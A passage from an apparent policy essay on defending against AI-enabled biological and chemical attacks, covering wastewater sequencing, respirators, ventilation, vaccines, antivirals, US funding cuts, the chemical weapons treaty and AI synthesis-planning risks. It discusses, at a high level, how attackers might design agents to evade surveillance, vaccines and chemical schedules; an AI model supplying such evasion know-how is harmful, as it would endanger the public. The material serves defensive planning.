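An agent-specific defence works against one pathogen or a few close relatives. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine, for example, only helps if the attacker uses smallpox or something very like it. A pathogen-agnostic defence works even if nobody knows in advance which pathogen an attacker will use. A respirator filter, for example, catches particles that carry a new virus as well as those that carry an old one. Vaccine platforms fall between the two. They are manufacturing methods that developers can adapt to a new pathogen by changing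 one component, but the developers must first know what the pathogen is.

The lead time for any public defence includes preparation before an attack and the work that remains afterwards. A government can do nearly all the work on respirators beforehand, but the final design, trials and production of a vaccine against an unknown virus must wait for the virus's genome. Timing is therefore a reason to favour pathogen-agnostic defences, which a government can finish early without wasting money on the wrong pathogen.

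Respirators and cleaner air also make slower defences, such as vaccines, more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors discover an outbreak when 100 people have caught the virus, and that infections double every week. 100 days later, about 2 million people would have caught it. If respirators and cleaner air slowed the doubling to once every two weeks, the total would be about 14,000. A vaccine that arrived then would protect far more people in the second case.

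### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

Most disease surveillance looks for pathogens that scientists already know. A standard PCR test uses short probes that stick only to the genome of a chosen pathogen, so it often misses a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software matches them to known organisms. Fragments with no match can be the first sign of a new threat.

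The main weakness of wastewater sequencing is sensitivity. According to *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity*, the great majority of the genetic material in wastewater comes from bacteria, and most of the viral material comes from viruses that infect bacteria. McLaren (2026), in *New preprint*, reports on sequencing wastewater from aircraft, which could detect a virus as travellers carry it between continents. He cautions that how much other microbes obscure the virus can affect detection more than whose waste is sampled.

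Targeted sequencing is more sensitive but covers less. In *Developing and Benchmarking One Health Genomic Surveillance Tools for Influenza A Virus*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of picking out influenza, which is scarce in wastewater. Their own method was sensitive, fast and cheap, but it relied on certain stretches of the genome being intact and unchanged, so it covered fewer subtypes. Laboratories also have to update such methods as viruses mutate, according to *Sequencing the wastewater virome*. In *Testing wastewater for public health*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes running both kinds of sequencing side by side.

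The sensitivity of untargeted sequencing depends on how much sequencing is done. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a way to estimate sensitivity from the share of sequencing reads (the fragments a machine has read) that come from a pathogen when 1 per cent of the population has it. Suppose that share is one in 100 million. A billion reads would then contain about ten from the pathogen when 1 per cent of people are infected, and about one when 0.1 per cent are. If analysts need ten reads to recognise a new virus, finding it at 0.1 per cent takes ten times as much sequencing as finding it at 1 per cent.

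How much warning the extra sequencing adds depends on how fast the pathogen spreads. It adds about 13 days if infections double every four days, and about ten months if they double every three months. Hospitals would probably notice a fast, severe disease within weeks anyway, so sequencing is likely to be most valuable against a slow, silent one. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's detection team, is especially concerned about a "stealth" pathogen, such as a faster-spreading counterpart of HIV, which could infect very large numbers of people before anyone knew what to test for.

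The United States already has a small working network of this kind. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that the CASPER network collected over two years from 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, or about 4 per cent of the population. The results followed known trends in COVID-19, influenza and another common respiratory virus. This is good evidence that the method tracks widespread viruses, but it doesn't establish how early the network would detect a new one. The Nucleic Acid Observatory also searches the data for signs of genetic engineering, which could reveal a deliberate release.

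A national system might take two to three years to build. Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, proposes that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sequence three sets of samples:

- nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports
- wastewater from aircraft at six airports
- samples from patients with respiratory illness who have tested negative for known pathogens

The CDC already collects samples like these, but its funding covers only targeted tests. Grimm's simulations suggest that the swabs would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015 per cent of air travellers (about one in 6,700) had caught it. Results would take a day for swabs and up to two days for wastewater. Developing software that can search billions of reads a day would take two to four years, partly overlapping with the first stage. Grimm works for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, so these estimates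 come from a supporter, and nobody has tested them at national scale.

Even the best detection system only tells people that they need the other defences.

### Respirators that people can use again

A respirator fits tightly to the face, so the wearer breathes through its filter rather than around the edges. The filter's fibres catch particles through collisions and electric charge, which work regardless of which organism the particle contains. US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator cuts the particles its wearer inhales by a factor of ten.

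Disposable respirators can provide that protection, but users soon have to replace them. In March 2020 the US health department said the national stockpile held only about 1 per cent of the masks the country might need in a year of a severe pandemic. A reusable respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece that lasts for years, and its filters need replacing occasionally. If 10 million essential workers each used one disposable respirator a shift for 200 shifts, they would need 2 billion, compared with 10 million reusable ones plus spare filters.

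Factories and hospitals already use reusable respirators, so a government would have little research to do before ordering them. Filling a stockpile would probably take one to three years, depending mostly on the size of the order and the number of manufacturers. Making respirators after an attack would be much harder, because every country would want the same filters at once.

Workers could collect respirators within days if they were stored at their own hospital, power station or food depot, but deliveries from a few national warehouses might take weeks. Workers also need to try them on beforehand, because a poor seal lets in unfiltered air. Reusable respirators can muffle speech and become uncomfortable over a long shift, and few people would wear one at home, where respiratory viruses spread easily. These respirators may therefore do more to keep hospitals and essential services running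 than to stop an outbreak on their own.

### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, filtration removes particles from the air already in the room, and ultraviolet light leaves microbes in place but stops them from infecting anyone. Engineers compare all three in equivalent air changes per hour, the number of times an hour that a room's full volume of air would need replacing with clean air to have the same effect. In a well-mixed room with an infected person in it, the concentration of virus settles at:

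concentration = virus released per hour ÷ (room volume × equivalent air changes per hour)

Raising the ventilation rate from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration by two-thirds. Adding another four, to reach ten, removes only 40 per cent of what remains. The worst-ventilated rooms therefore gain most from each extra air change. Since 2023, the CDC has advised building owners to aim for at least five an hour.

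Staff can plug in a portable air filter within minutes if they already have one. Installing better filters in existing ventilation systems might take a large organisation months, and rebuilding the ventilation could take years. Governments can do much of this work gradually through building standards and routine renovation, and occupants get fewer ordinary infections in the meantime.

Far-ultraviolet light is the least mature of these options. Conventional germicidal lamps can damage skin and eyes, so installers have to shield people from the beam. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometres, which damages microbes but hardly penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes. In principle, they could treat the air in an occupied room, including the air between two people who are talking. Laboratory evidence that the light disables airborne microbes is strong, but there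 is much less evidence about how far it reduces infections in real buildings and how safe it is over many years. The lamps also produce some ozone, which ventilation has to remove. Even with enough money, settling these questions and expanding production would probably take several years.

None of these measures requires identifying the pathogen, but it must spread through indoor air for them to help much. They would do little against a disease spread through food, insects or sex. Clean air also gives less protection at very close range, where someone may inhale another person's breath before it mixes with the air in the rest of the room.

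### Vaccines within 100 days

*The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit*, from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), reports that the first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, compared with a previous record of nearly five years. The 326 days run from the release of the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 to Britain's authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December.

The count leaves out most of the work, which scientists did before COVID-19 appeared. They had spent decades learning to make mRNA, the genetic instructions in these vaccines, survive long enough in the body to be useful. Research on SARS and MERS, diseases caused by related coronaviruses, had identified the spike protein as the best target and shown how to hold it in the right shape. According to Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?*, that research contributed greatly to the speed of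 the COVID-19 vaccines. As a result, the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine only 65 days after the genome's release. Most of the remaining time went to trials, manufacturing and review. A vaccine against a virus from a family that nobody had studied would probably have taken much longer.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 have endorsed, tries to make that speed routine. It aims to have accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments and an authorised vaccine, ready for production at scale, within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat. Gavi reports an estimate that faster approval and other improvements could bring the vaccine down to 250 days. Getting from there to 100 depends on work that developers and governments finish in advance:

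- **Prototype vaccines.** CEPI wants a library that covers the 25 families of viruses known to infect people, so developers can adapt a tested design.
- **Trial networks.** CEPI's *What will it take?* calls for hospitals and laboratories in many countries to agree on procedures beforehand, so that they can start recruiting volunteers at once.
- **Signs of immunity.** If scientists know which immune response protects people, they can measure it in blood samples and spend less time waiting to see who falls ill.
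- **Factories.** Bennett and Embry (2025), in *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, recommend "warm" factories, which stay in use between outbreaks and can switch to a pandemic vaccine. They would also take the library's vaccines through early human trials before any emergency.
- **Legal authority.** Regulators need emergency powers, and they can save time by reviewing a platform's safety and manufacturing before developers adapt it to a new virus.

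By January 2026 the 100-day target was still out of reach in many areas, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). CEPI had projects related to 13 virus families. In the Secretariat's latest annual scorecard, only three vaccine candidates for the priority diseases had moved into a later phase of trials. Although H5N1 bird flu was spreading widely in animals, governments and companies spent about $50 million on H5N1 research in the 2024 financial year, similar to what they spent on SARS and MERS before COVID-19. The systems for starting an emergency response had still not been tested enough. Japan is building factories that can switch from other medicines to emergency vaccines, but they will not be ready until 2028.

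Meeting the target would produce an authorised vaccine and a production plan by day 100, but not yet the billions of doses needed to protect most people. At the end of 2021, more than a year after Britain authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, about four in ten people worldwide had not received a first dose of any. CEPI (2022) itself warned that speed should not distract from manufacturing at scale and fair access, and said that the world should pursue the 100-day goal only with the right safeguards, particularly for safety.

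### Drugs that work against many viruses

A broad-spectrum antiviral blocks something that many viruses share, such as the enzyme that copies their genes, or a process in human cells that they all use. If a drug is already in stock and works against the new virus, doctors can use it months before a vaccine arrives. It can also help people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccination.

"Broad-spectrum" usually means effective against several viruses in one family, and seldom against all viruses. Even a drug that works against one virus may fail against another in the same family. The United States stockpiled the drug tecovirimat for smallpox after animal studies suggested that it would work. In 2024, two trials found that it healed the sores of mpox, a related disease, no faster than a placebo. These results are a reason not to rely on a single drug, though they don't show that tecovirimat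 would fail against smallpox.

The 100 Days Mission calls for at least two drug candidates, ready for mid-stage trials in patients, for each of the most dangerous virus families. A new drug often takes a decade or more to develop, so work that starts today may not produce one before the late 2030s. After an attack, doctors would still have to test a candidate in patients, because they can't prove that a drug treats a new disease before anyone has it.

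The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that spending on treatments for its priority diseases fell by 63 per cent in the 2023 financial year and by another 39 per cent in 2024, leaving about 23 per cent of the original sum. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health closed its antiviral discovery centres, a programme of about $577 million. Companies have dropped several candidate treatments as outbreaks faded or company plans changed. A new Therapeutics Development Coalition plans to coordinate early research, probably beginning with two virus families, but it has little money so far.

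The research on preventive drugs is more encouraging than the funding for it. In a trial with 5,000 adults, one dose of a long-lasting influenza drug gave about 76 per cent protection for a whole season. An interferon nasal spray reduced COVID-19 infections by 40 per cent among adults with cancer. A similar drug that worked against a new virus could protect nurses and other exposed workers while they waited for a vaccine. Drugs that work across several virus families are at a much earlier stage, and some have been tested only in cells and mice.

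### What has to exist before an attack

The next table separates preparation from response. The preparation times for sequencing come from Grimm's plan, and the target for vaccines comes from the 100 Days Mission. The other times are rough estimates.

| Defence | What must exist beforehand | Time to prepare | What remains after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted sequencing | Regular samples, laboratories, software, permission to share data | 2–4 years | A first result in 1–2 days, then confirmation |
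| Reusable respirators | A stockpile near users, spare filters, fit-testing | 1–3 years | Days to hand them out |
| Portable air filters | A stock in schools, clinics and workplaces | Months to 2 years | Minutes to switch on |
| Better ventilation | Building standards and renovated systems | Years to decades | Minutes to turn up |
| Far-ultraviolet light | Safety evidence, standards, factories, installed lamps | Probably 5 years or more | Minutes to switch on |
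| Adaptable vaccines | Prototypes, trial networks, warm factories, emergency powers | 5–10 years for broad coverage | A target of 100 days to authorisation, then months of production |
| Broad-spectrum antivirals | Tested drugs, a stockpile, trial networks, emergency powers | 10 years or more | Weeks if a stocked drug works, otherwise months of trials |

Respirators and portable filters could be ready soonest, and they need no scientific breakthrough. Drugs and vaccines would take longest and leave the most work until after an attack. If a government waits for proof of the danger, the delay therefore matters least for respirators and most for antivirals. Drugs and vaccines are still needed because people can't wear respirators indefinitely, and immunity protects them wherever they go.

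An emergency response requires legal authority as well as money, so officials need to know in advance who can release a stockpile, authorise a trial or pay a factory to change production. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat considers it most important that any trigger for a response be tied to actions governments have already agreed on. This would be an if-then commitment with an outbreak as the trigger.

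### American policy since 2025

In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan it first published in 2021. The update, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for investment in AI that can spot unusual patterns of disease, help design drugs and vaccines, and trace an attack to its source. It also calls for secure facilities for testing AI models before release. The Commission writes that the necessary datasets, testing facilities and experts must be in place before a crisis. The Commission cannot fund any of this, and the update gives no budget or deadlines.

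The US government had already cut some of the work that AI was supposed to speed up. On 5 August 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that BARDA, the federal agency that funds the development of medical countermeasures, would end 22 mRNA projects. The government valued them at nearly $500 million, but the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks this was probably the contracts' maximum value, so the amount withdrawn may have been less. In May, the health department had also cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026).

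Kennedy said mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and carry more risks than benefits. Euronews' *آر إف كيه جونيور يسحب 500 مليون دولار من تمويل تطوير اللقاح* (2025) reported that he preferred whole-virus vaccines and new platforms that would keep working as viruses mutate, and that he hoped for a "universal" vaccine. His department said its other work with mRNA would continue. Infectious disease specialists replied that the technology was safe and effective. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota said he had not seen a more dangerous public health decision in 50 years.

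Giving up fast vaccine projects before their replacements work lengthens the wait for a vaccine if an attack comes soon. Nobody has a universal vaccine yet, and to make a traditional one, manufacturers usually have to grow a virus, or parts of it, in eggs or large vats. It is still reasonable to support several platforms, since none suits every pathogen, and a universal vaccine would be closer to a defence against any pathogen than anything now available.

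Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave a different reason in early 2026. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026), he said the FDA believed in the technology but that companies had earned more than $50 billion from it and could pay for their own research. That argument is fair for products with regular customers, such as seasonal flu vaccines, but much weaker for vaccines against a virus that is not yet infecting people, because a company can't count on selling them.

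Private funding has not obviously filled the gap. In January 2026, Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed growing opposition to immunisation among US officials. The vaccine researcher Drew Weissman told Undark that the private contribution was "very minor". CEPI has given Moderna $54 million, about 7 per cent of the value of the cancelled Moderna contract.

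Some later decisions have been more favorable to vaccines. The FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine in February 2026, then reversed that decision a week later. An FDA panel has since backed the vaccine unanimously, and a federal court has blocked some of Kennedy's changes to vaccine policy, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. These decisions help preserve a market for vaccines, but they do not replace research on pandemic viruses. In a further sign of shifting priorities at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a leading US funder of such research, staff were ordered to remove references to biodefense and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

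The cuts also weaken the case for holding AI back, which assumes that governments would use the extra time to prepare.

### When defensive research helps an attacker

Work on countermeasures can itself create dangerous knowledge, materials or skills. The scientists who made horsepox from synthetic DNA said they hoped to develop a better smallpox vaccine, but critics argued that their methods could also help someone make smallpox. The people who do the work are also a source of risk. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in recent US history. He died before any trial, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

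AI could increase the risk that vaccine development helps attackers. A model that predicts which mutations would defeat a vaccine can help vaccine developers prepare a better one, but the same predictions would be useful to an attacker. A large vaccine programme also increases the number of laboratories and people with relevant training.

Preparing some defences creates much more risk than preparing others. Respirators, filters and ventilation require no work with dangerous pathogens. Sequencing sewage mostly identifies what is already there, although publishing exactly what a system would miss could help someone evade detection. Vaccine developers can do much of their work with harmless fragments or weakened relatives of a virus. The greatest hazard comes from making a pathogen more harmful to prepare for it. A government can refuse to fund that work and still support the rest.

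Stopping all research on vaccines and drugs would also leave people without new defences against natural outbreaks, which will continue. It would be better to start with the safest work, restrict access to the most sensitive results and require a strong reason for any experiment that could create a new danger.

### Designing around a known defence

Attackers can also study a defence and choose a weapon that avoids it. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) argues that US planners wrongly treat natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as one problem. A natural virus emerges regardless of what is in a stockpile, but an attacker could use AI to design a pathogen that evades surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Nabi recommends putting more effort into monitoring DNA orders and equipment sales, and into identifying who carried out an attack.

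Nabi's argument is strongest against agent-specific defences. If a government buys one drug for one virus, an attacker who knows this can choose another virus or try to make the first one resistant. The argument is weaker against untargeted sequencing, which records even unfamiliar genomes, though someone still has to recognise them as dangerous. Grimm imagines software that finds a sequence with no close match, predicts the shape of the protein it encodes and detects a resemblance to a protein that influenza uses to enter cells. A completely unfamiliar virus would be harder to spot, but present design tools appear unable to make one, since every working virus in the Stanford experiment closely resembled a known one.

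The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, which scientists identified in November 2021, evaded many of the antibodies that the first vaccines produced, but those vaccines still gave good protection against severe illness. The United States did not authorise updated boosters until about nine months later, even though the factories, trial sites and customers already existed. Changing an existing vaccine can therefore take far longer than 100 days. An attacker might make a virus that evades vaccines better than a naturally evolved one, but would have to do so without making it less able to spread.

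Physical defences are harder to design around. Genetic changes won't get a virus through a good filter if it still travels in droplets or particles that the filter can catch. An attacker's best options would be to use a pathogen that spreads some other way, or to release it before people know they need protection. The first option would rule out many of the agents most likely to cause a fast pandemic. The second is a reason to improve the air in buildings all the time, since ventilation and filters can work before anyone has detected an attack.

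## Whether the argument holds for chemical weapons

The argument for acting early is mostly about pandemics, which a chemical weapon can't cause. Governments also began building chemical defences long before modern AI. A treaty already bans chemical weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants around the world. The treaty against biological weapons has no such inspectors. AI developers nevertheless tend to treat the two kinds of weapon as one risk, which can hide how different the timing is.

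### Harm that depends on quantity

The harm from a chemical attack depends on how much of the agent the attackers make, how toxic it is and how much of it reaches people. To harm twice as many people, they have to roughly double one of these. A contagious virus doesn't have that limit, because each infected person produces more of the virus.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that failed with anthrax, made sarin and used it to kill people in Matsumoto in 1994, a year before the Tokyo attack. The cult also built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked as planned. So thirty years ago a small group could make a chemical weapon without AI, but couldn't make enough to kill on the scale its leaders wanted.

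The premise that one failure of prevention may be enough for a catastrophe is weaker for chemical weapons, because a chemical attack would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country is unprotected for three years and has a 5 per cent chance of an attack in each year. If a chemical attack would kill 100 people, the expected number of deaths is 15. If a biological attack would start a pandemic that killed a million, it is 150,000. A chemical attack also ends by itself, so a government that was unprepared for one can prepare for the next. States can do far more harm than a cult. Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000 people. But states with chemical industries need AI less.

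An attack is also less likely to be the first clear proof of the danger. A toxic chemical can't multiply if it escapes, and the treaty lets governments make small quantities for research into protection. A specialist laboratory could therefore try to make a molecule that an AI system had proposed and measure its toxicity, whereas nobody could safely make and test a new pandemic virus.

The premise that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it is released does hold for chemistry. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, describes tools that work backwards from a target molecule to the simpler chemicals needed to make it. Some companies offer these tools online with little or no check on who uses them. Others are open-source, so anyone can run them on their own computer.

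Some countermeasures against chemical weapons may take longer to build than AI takes to improve, but others may not, and several already exist. However, a nerve agent can kill within minutes, whereas an infection usually takes days to cause illness. A detector or antidote that isn't already nearby will therefore do little for the first victims of a chemical attack.

### The treaty and the defences around it

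The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, bans countries from developing, making, storing, transferring or using chemical weapons. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical someone intends to use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the treaty's lists because industry and water companies need so much of it, but a government that uses it as a weapon breaks the treaty.

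The lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and how closely inspectors check it. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin, that have few or no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some peaceful uses, usually on a small scale, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. All three include precursors, the ingredients used to make other chemicals.

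The OPCW has overseen the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes. It also inspects industrial sites to check that nobody is making more chemical weapons. Before the COVID-19 pandemic it carried out 241 of these inspections a year. In its statement to other members, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India noted that only 210 were planned for 2026 and urged a return to 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so even 241 inspections would reach at most about one in twenty each year. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection almost anywhere, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

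The Australia Group, an export-control arrangement between 42 countries and the European Union, dates from 1985, after Iraq had used imported materials to make chemical weapons. Its members agree to require licences for exports of listed precursors and production equipment. The arrangement isn't legally binding, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

Controls inside a country can be weaker. The United States had a programme that made companies protect dangerous chemicals from theft, but Congress let it expire in July 2023 and had not renewed it two years later. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports a warning from the US Department of Homeland Security that known gaps in American biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI tools, could make dangerous research more likely. Congress could close some of these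 gaps without waiting for research on AI.

If prevention fails, emergency crews need detectors to identify the chemical and antidotes to treat the victims. Deliveries from the main US national stockpile can take up to 12 hours, which is far too long for people exposed to a nerve agent. The government therefore keeps containers of nerve-agent antidotes at more than 1,300 hospitals, fire stations and other sites, under a programme called CHEMPACK. More than 90 per cent of Americans live within an hour of one. An hour is still too long for the worst affected, who would depend on what the first ambulances carried.

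These defences depend on lists to very different degrees.

| Defence | Does it rely on a list? | What happens with an unlisted agent |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty's ban | No | Making it as a weapon is still illegal |
| Routine inspections | Partly | Inspectors visit some plants that make unlisted chemicals, but mainly look for listed ones |
| Export controls | Mostly | The ingredients usually need no licence unless someone suspects their purpose |
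| Detectors | Often | A detector may miss it or mistake it for something else |
| Nerve-agent antidotes | No | They may help if it affects the body in the same way |

None of this has stopped governments that are willing to break the treaty. Britain told the OPCW's members in November 2026 that Russia was the gravest threat to the Convention, citing the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in England and the use of riot control agents in Ukraine. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the text of that speech, also welcomed a return to 241 inspections in 2027. The OPCW can try to establish who was responsible for an attack but can't punish anyone. Its reports go to the UN Security Council, as Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body* explains, and Russia has a veto there. Better AI safeguards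 would do little about this problem.

### Chemicals on no list

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons came in 2022 from Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked in drug discovery and arms control. Drug designers use AI models to propose new molecules and reject those likely to be toxic. The team changed a commercial model to favour toxicity, and it produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons.

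The experiment took place entirely on a computer, so it did not establish that anyone could make the new molecules or that they would be as toxic as the model predicted. A usable weapon would also have to be stable enough to store and spread, and an attacker would need the ingredients and equipment to make it in quantity. The experiment is good evidence that AI can propose candidates faster than any committee could add them to a list, but it is weak evidence about how many would work.

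The schedules can fall behind even without AI. In the early 1990s, a Russian chemist described the Soviet programme that produced the Novichok agents. The OPCW's members didn't add these agents to Schedule 1 until after the 2018 attack, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The general ban applied all along, but until then governments had no specific duty to declare the agents. The OPCW working group reports that there is still little public information about the chemicals added in 2020. This lack of information makes it harder for the OPCW to choose detectors and protective equipment.

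An unlisted agent would appeal most to a state that wanted to avoid detection or blame. Terrorists have less reason to invent one, since they can misuse an industrial chemical or copy an older weapon, as Aum did. AI help with known agents is therefore probably the more immediate concern with small groups, while novel agents are probably the greater concern with states.

AI could also help attackers get around controls on ingredients. The working group warns that planning software might find ways to make known agents from unscheduled chemicals. The group lists practical skill, precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains as the traditional barriers. AI can reduce the skill needed for planning, but an attacker would still have to obtain the materials and find out whether a proposed method worked.

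Chemistry may be easier than biology for a beginner. The Norwegian bomb-maker whom Brent and McKelvey cite is a closer comparison for chemical weapons than for viruses. However, he worked without modern AI, so his case is also evidence that a determined person could already do a lot alone. Mistakes can also be more dangerous in chemistry. A tenfold scaling error, like those Claude Mythos 5.1 made, could kill someone making a toxic chemical.

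Automated laboratories could weaken the link between the person who plans the work and the purchase of materials. A cloud lab buys and handles the chemicals for its customers, so officials who look for suspicious purchases would see an order from a legitimate company. The working group concludes that monitoring purchases may then give "only a partial picture". But the company can check its customers and record every experiment, while an attacker working in a garage would keep no such record. A RAND study that the group cites identified only 15 organisations running cloud labs, few enough for a regulator to deal with individually. Many of these labs are set up for research, so they would probably be of limited use for making an agent in bulk.

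Delivery is also changing, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. In Defense News' *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024), Hong Li of the OPCW warns that attackers could adapt cheap drones to spread chemical weapons. Better delivery could matter more than a better molecule, because the harm depends on how much of the agent reaches people.

### What the OPCW and AI developers have found

The OPCW working group had 15 members from science and industry, who spent 2025 hearing from specialists and reviewing research. It made 16 recommendations, about half of which concern how the OPCW itself could use AI, for example to process governments' declarations or train inspectors. Others concern misuse:

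- The OPCW should keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and make them aware of the risks.
- It should work out with governments which signs could point to misuse, such as unusual requests to these tools.
- It should monitor automated laboratories and learn to judge the risks for itself.
- It should use AI to explore chemicals related to known weapons, including how to detect them.

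The last of these could save the most time. Many detectors compare a reading with a library of known chemicals, so they can have difficulty identifying new ones. AI can predict the reading a chemical would produce even if nobody has made it, and the working group wants to add such predictions to the libraries before anyone uses the chemicals. Someone would still have to check some of the predictions against real measurements. The OPCW would also have to protect the results, because a catalogue of promising unlisted agents would be just as useful to an attacker.

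The group did not measure how much AI helps anyone make a chemical weapon, and most of its warnings are about what could happen. RAND's research agenda is at a similarly early stage. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), written after five workshops with experts, sets out what researchers should study about AI and these weapons, including AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence. Its abstract does not estimate that effect.

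Some officials sound more certain. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, a senior US defence official, told a London conference in October 2026 that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. She may be right, but her statement covers four technologies together, so it can't establish how much AI adds.

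AI developers' tests provide little evidence about chemistry alone. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 categories each combine chemical and biological weapons, so a finding that a model may have CB-1 capabilities does not show that it could help with both. The three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed too much to settle the question.

The combined category could also miss smaller attacks. CB-1 requires catastrophic potential, which is much harder to achieve with a chemical than with a contagious virus, so a model could give real help with an attack like the one in Tokyo without clearly meeting the definition. OpenAI's High level may suit chemical weapons better. Developers could fix the problem by testing for chemical and biological weapons separately and reporting both results.

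### Which countermeasures need to come first

The most urgent job is to maintain existing defences by fully funding inspections, replacing antidotes before they expire and keeping chemical plants secure. These measures would be worthwhile even if AI made no further progress, because Aum made sarin without AI. Governments also shouldn't let them lapse while waiting for a study of AI, since an antidote has to be in place before an attack to be much use.

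AI developers can extend their refusals and filters to chemical weapons with little extra effort, and should do so before they have proof of uplift. Anthropic sensibly started with biology when it added filters to Claude Opus 4, since a pandemic was the greater danger, but this left chemistry for later. Cloud labs and companies that sell synthesis-planning tools could check customers' identities and block requests for prohibited chemicals, as the working group suggests. These checks wouldn't cover open-source tools, so controls on ingredients would still be necessary.

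Work on detector libraries should also start now, because much of it is done on computers and would help with known agents as well. Britain wants the OPCW to anticipate changes in technology "rather than react to them", and sees the treaty's next review conference, in 2028, as a chance to reform inspections. If members wait until 2028 to begin the technical work, they will probably have little to agree on at the conference.

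Additions to the schedules can usually wait until a specialist laboratory has confirmed that a molecule is both practical to make and dangerous, and the general ban covers the molecule in the meantime. Publicly listing thousands of AI-generated molecules before then would burden industry and show attackers where to look, although most of the molecules might never work as weapons.

New antidotes are the hardest case because waiting for proof could leave people without treatment for years, but nobody can develop a drug for every molecule that software generates. Governments could fund research now on treatments that work against many nerve agents, and commit to developing a specific antidote if a laboratory confirms that an agent resists the existing ones.

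Slowing AI development would be hard to justify by the risk of chemical weapons alone. A chemical attack would probably do less harm than a pandemic, attackers still need materials that governments can control, and researchers can get better evidence without creating something that spreads. That could change if AI and automated laboratories made it easy to produce large quantities from ordinary ingredients, because small groups have so far been limited mainly by how much they could produce.

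## What early action costs and what delay costs

A government that prepares for an AI-enabled attack may spend billions on a danger that never comes, but one that waits may have nothing ready if an attack happens. No policy removes both risks, so the choice depends on how bad each error would be and how likely an attack is.

### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose a programme costs *C* a year and would prevent a share *e* of the loss *H* from a catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a probability *p* of happening in any year, the programme prevents an average loss of *p* × *e* × *H* a year. It pays for itself when that amount is larger than *C*, or in other words when:

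*p* > *C* / (*eH*)

In an invented example, a programme might cost $10 billion a year and prevent 30 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. The break-even probability is then 10 ÷ (0.3 × 10,000), or about 0.33 per cent a year. The programme would be worth its cost if such a catastrophe happened more often than once in 300 years. The next table gives the total cost in a single year.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
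|---|---|---|
| Prepared | $10 billion | $7.01 trillion |
| Unprepared | Nothing | $10 trillion |

A year of unnecessary preparation costs $10 billion. Being unprepared in a year when preparation is needed costs an extra $2.99 trillion, about 300 times as much, so even a small probability of such a year can justify the programme.

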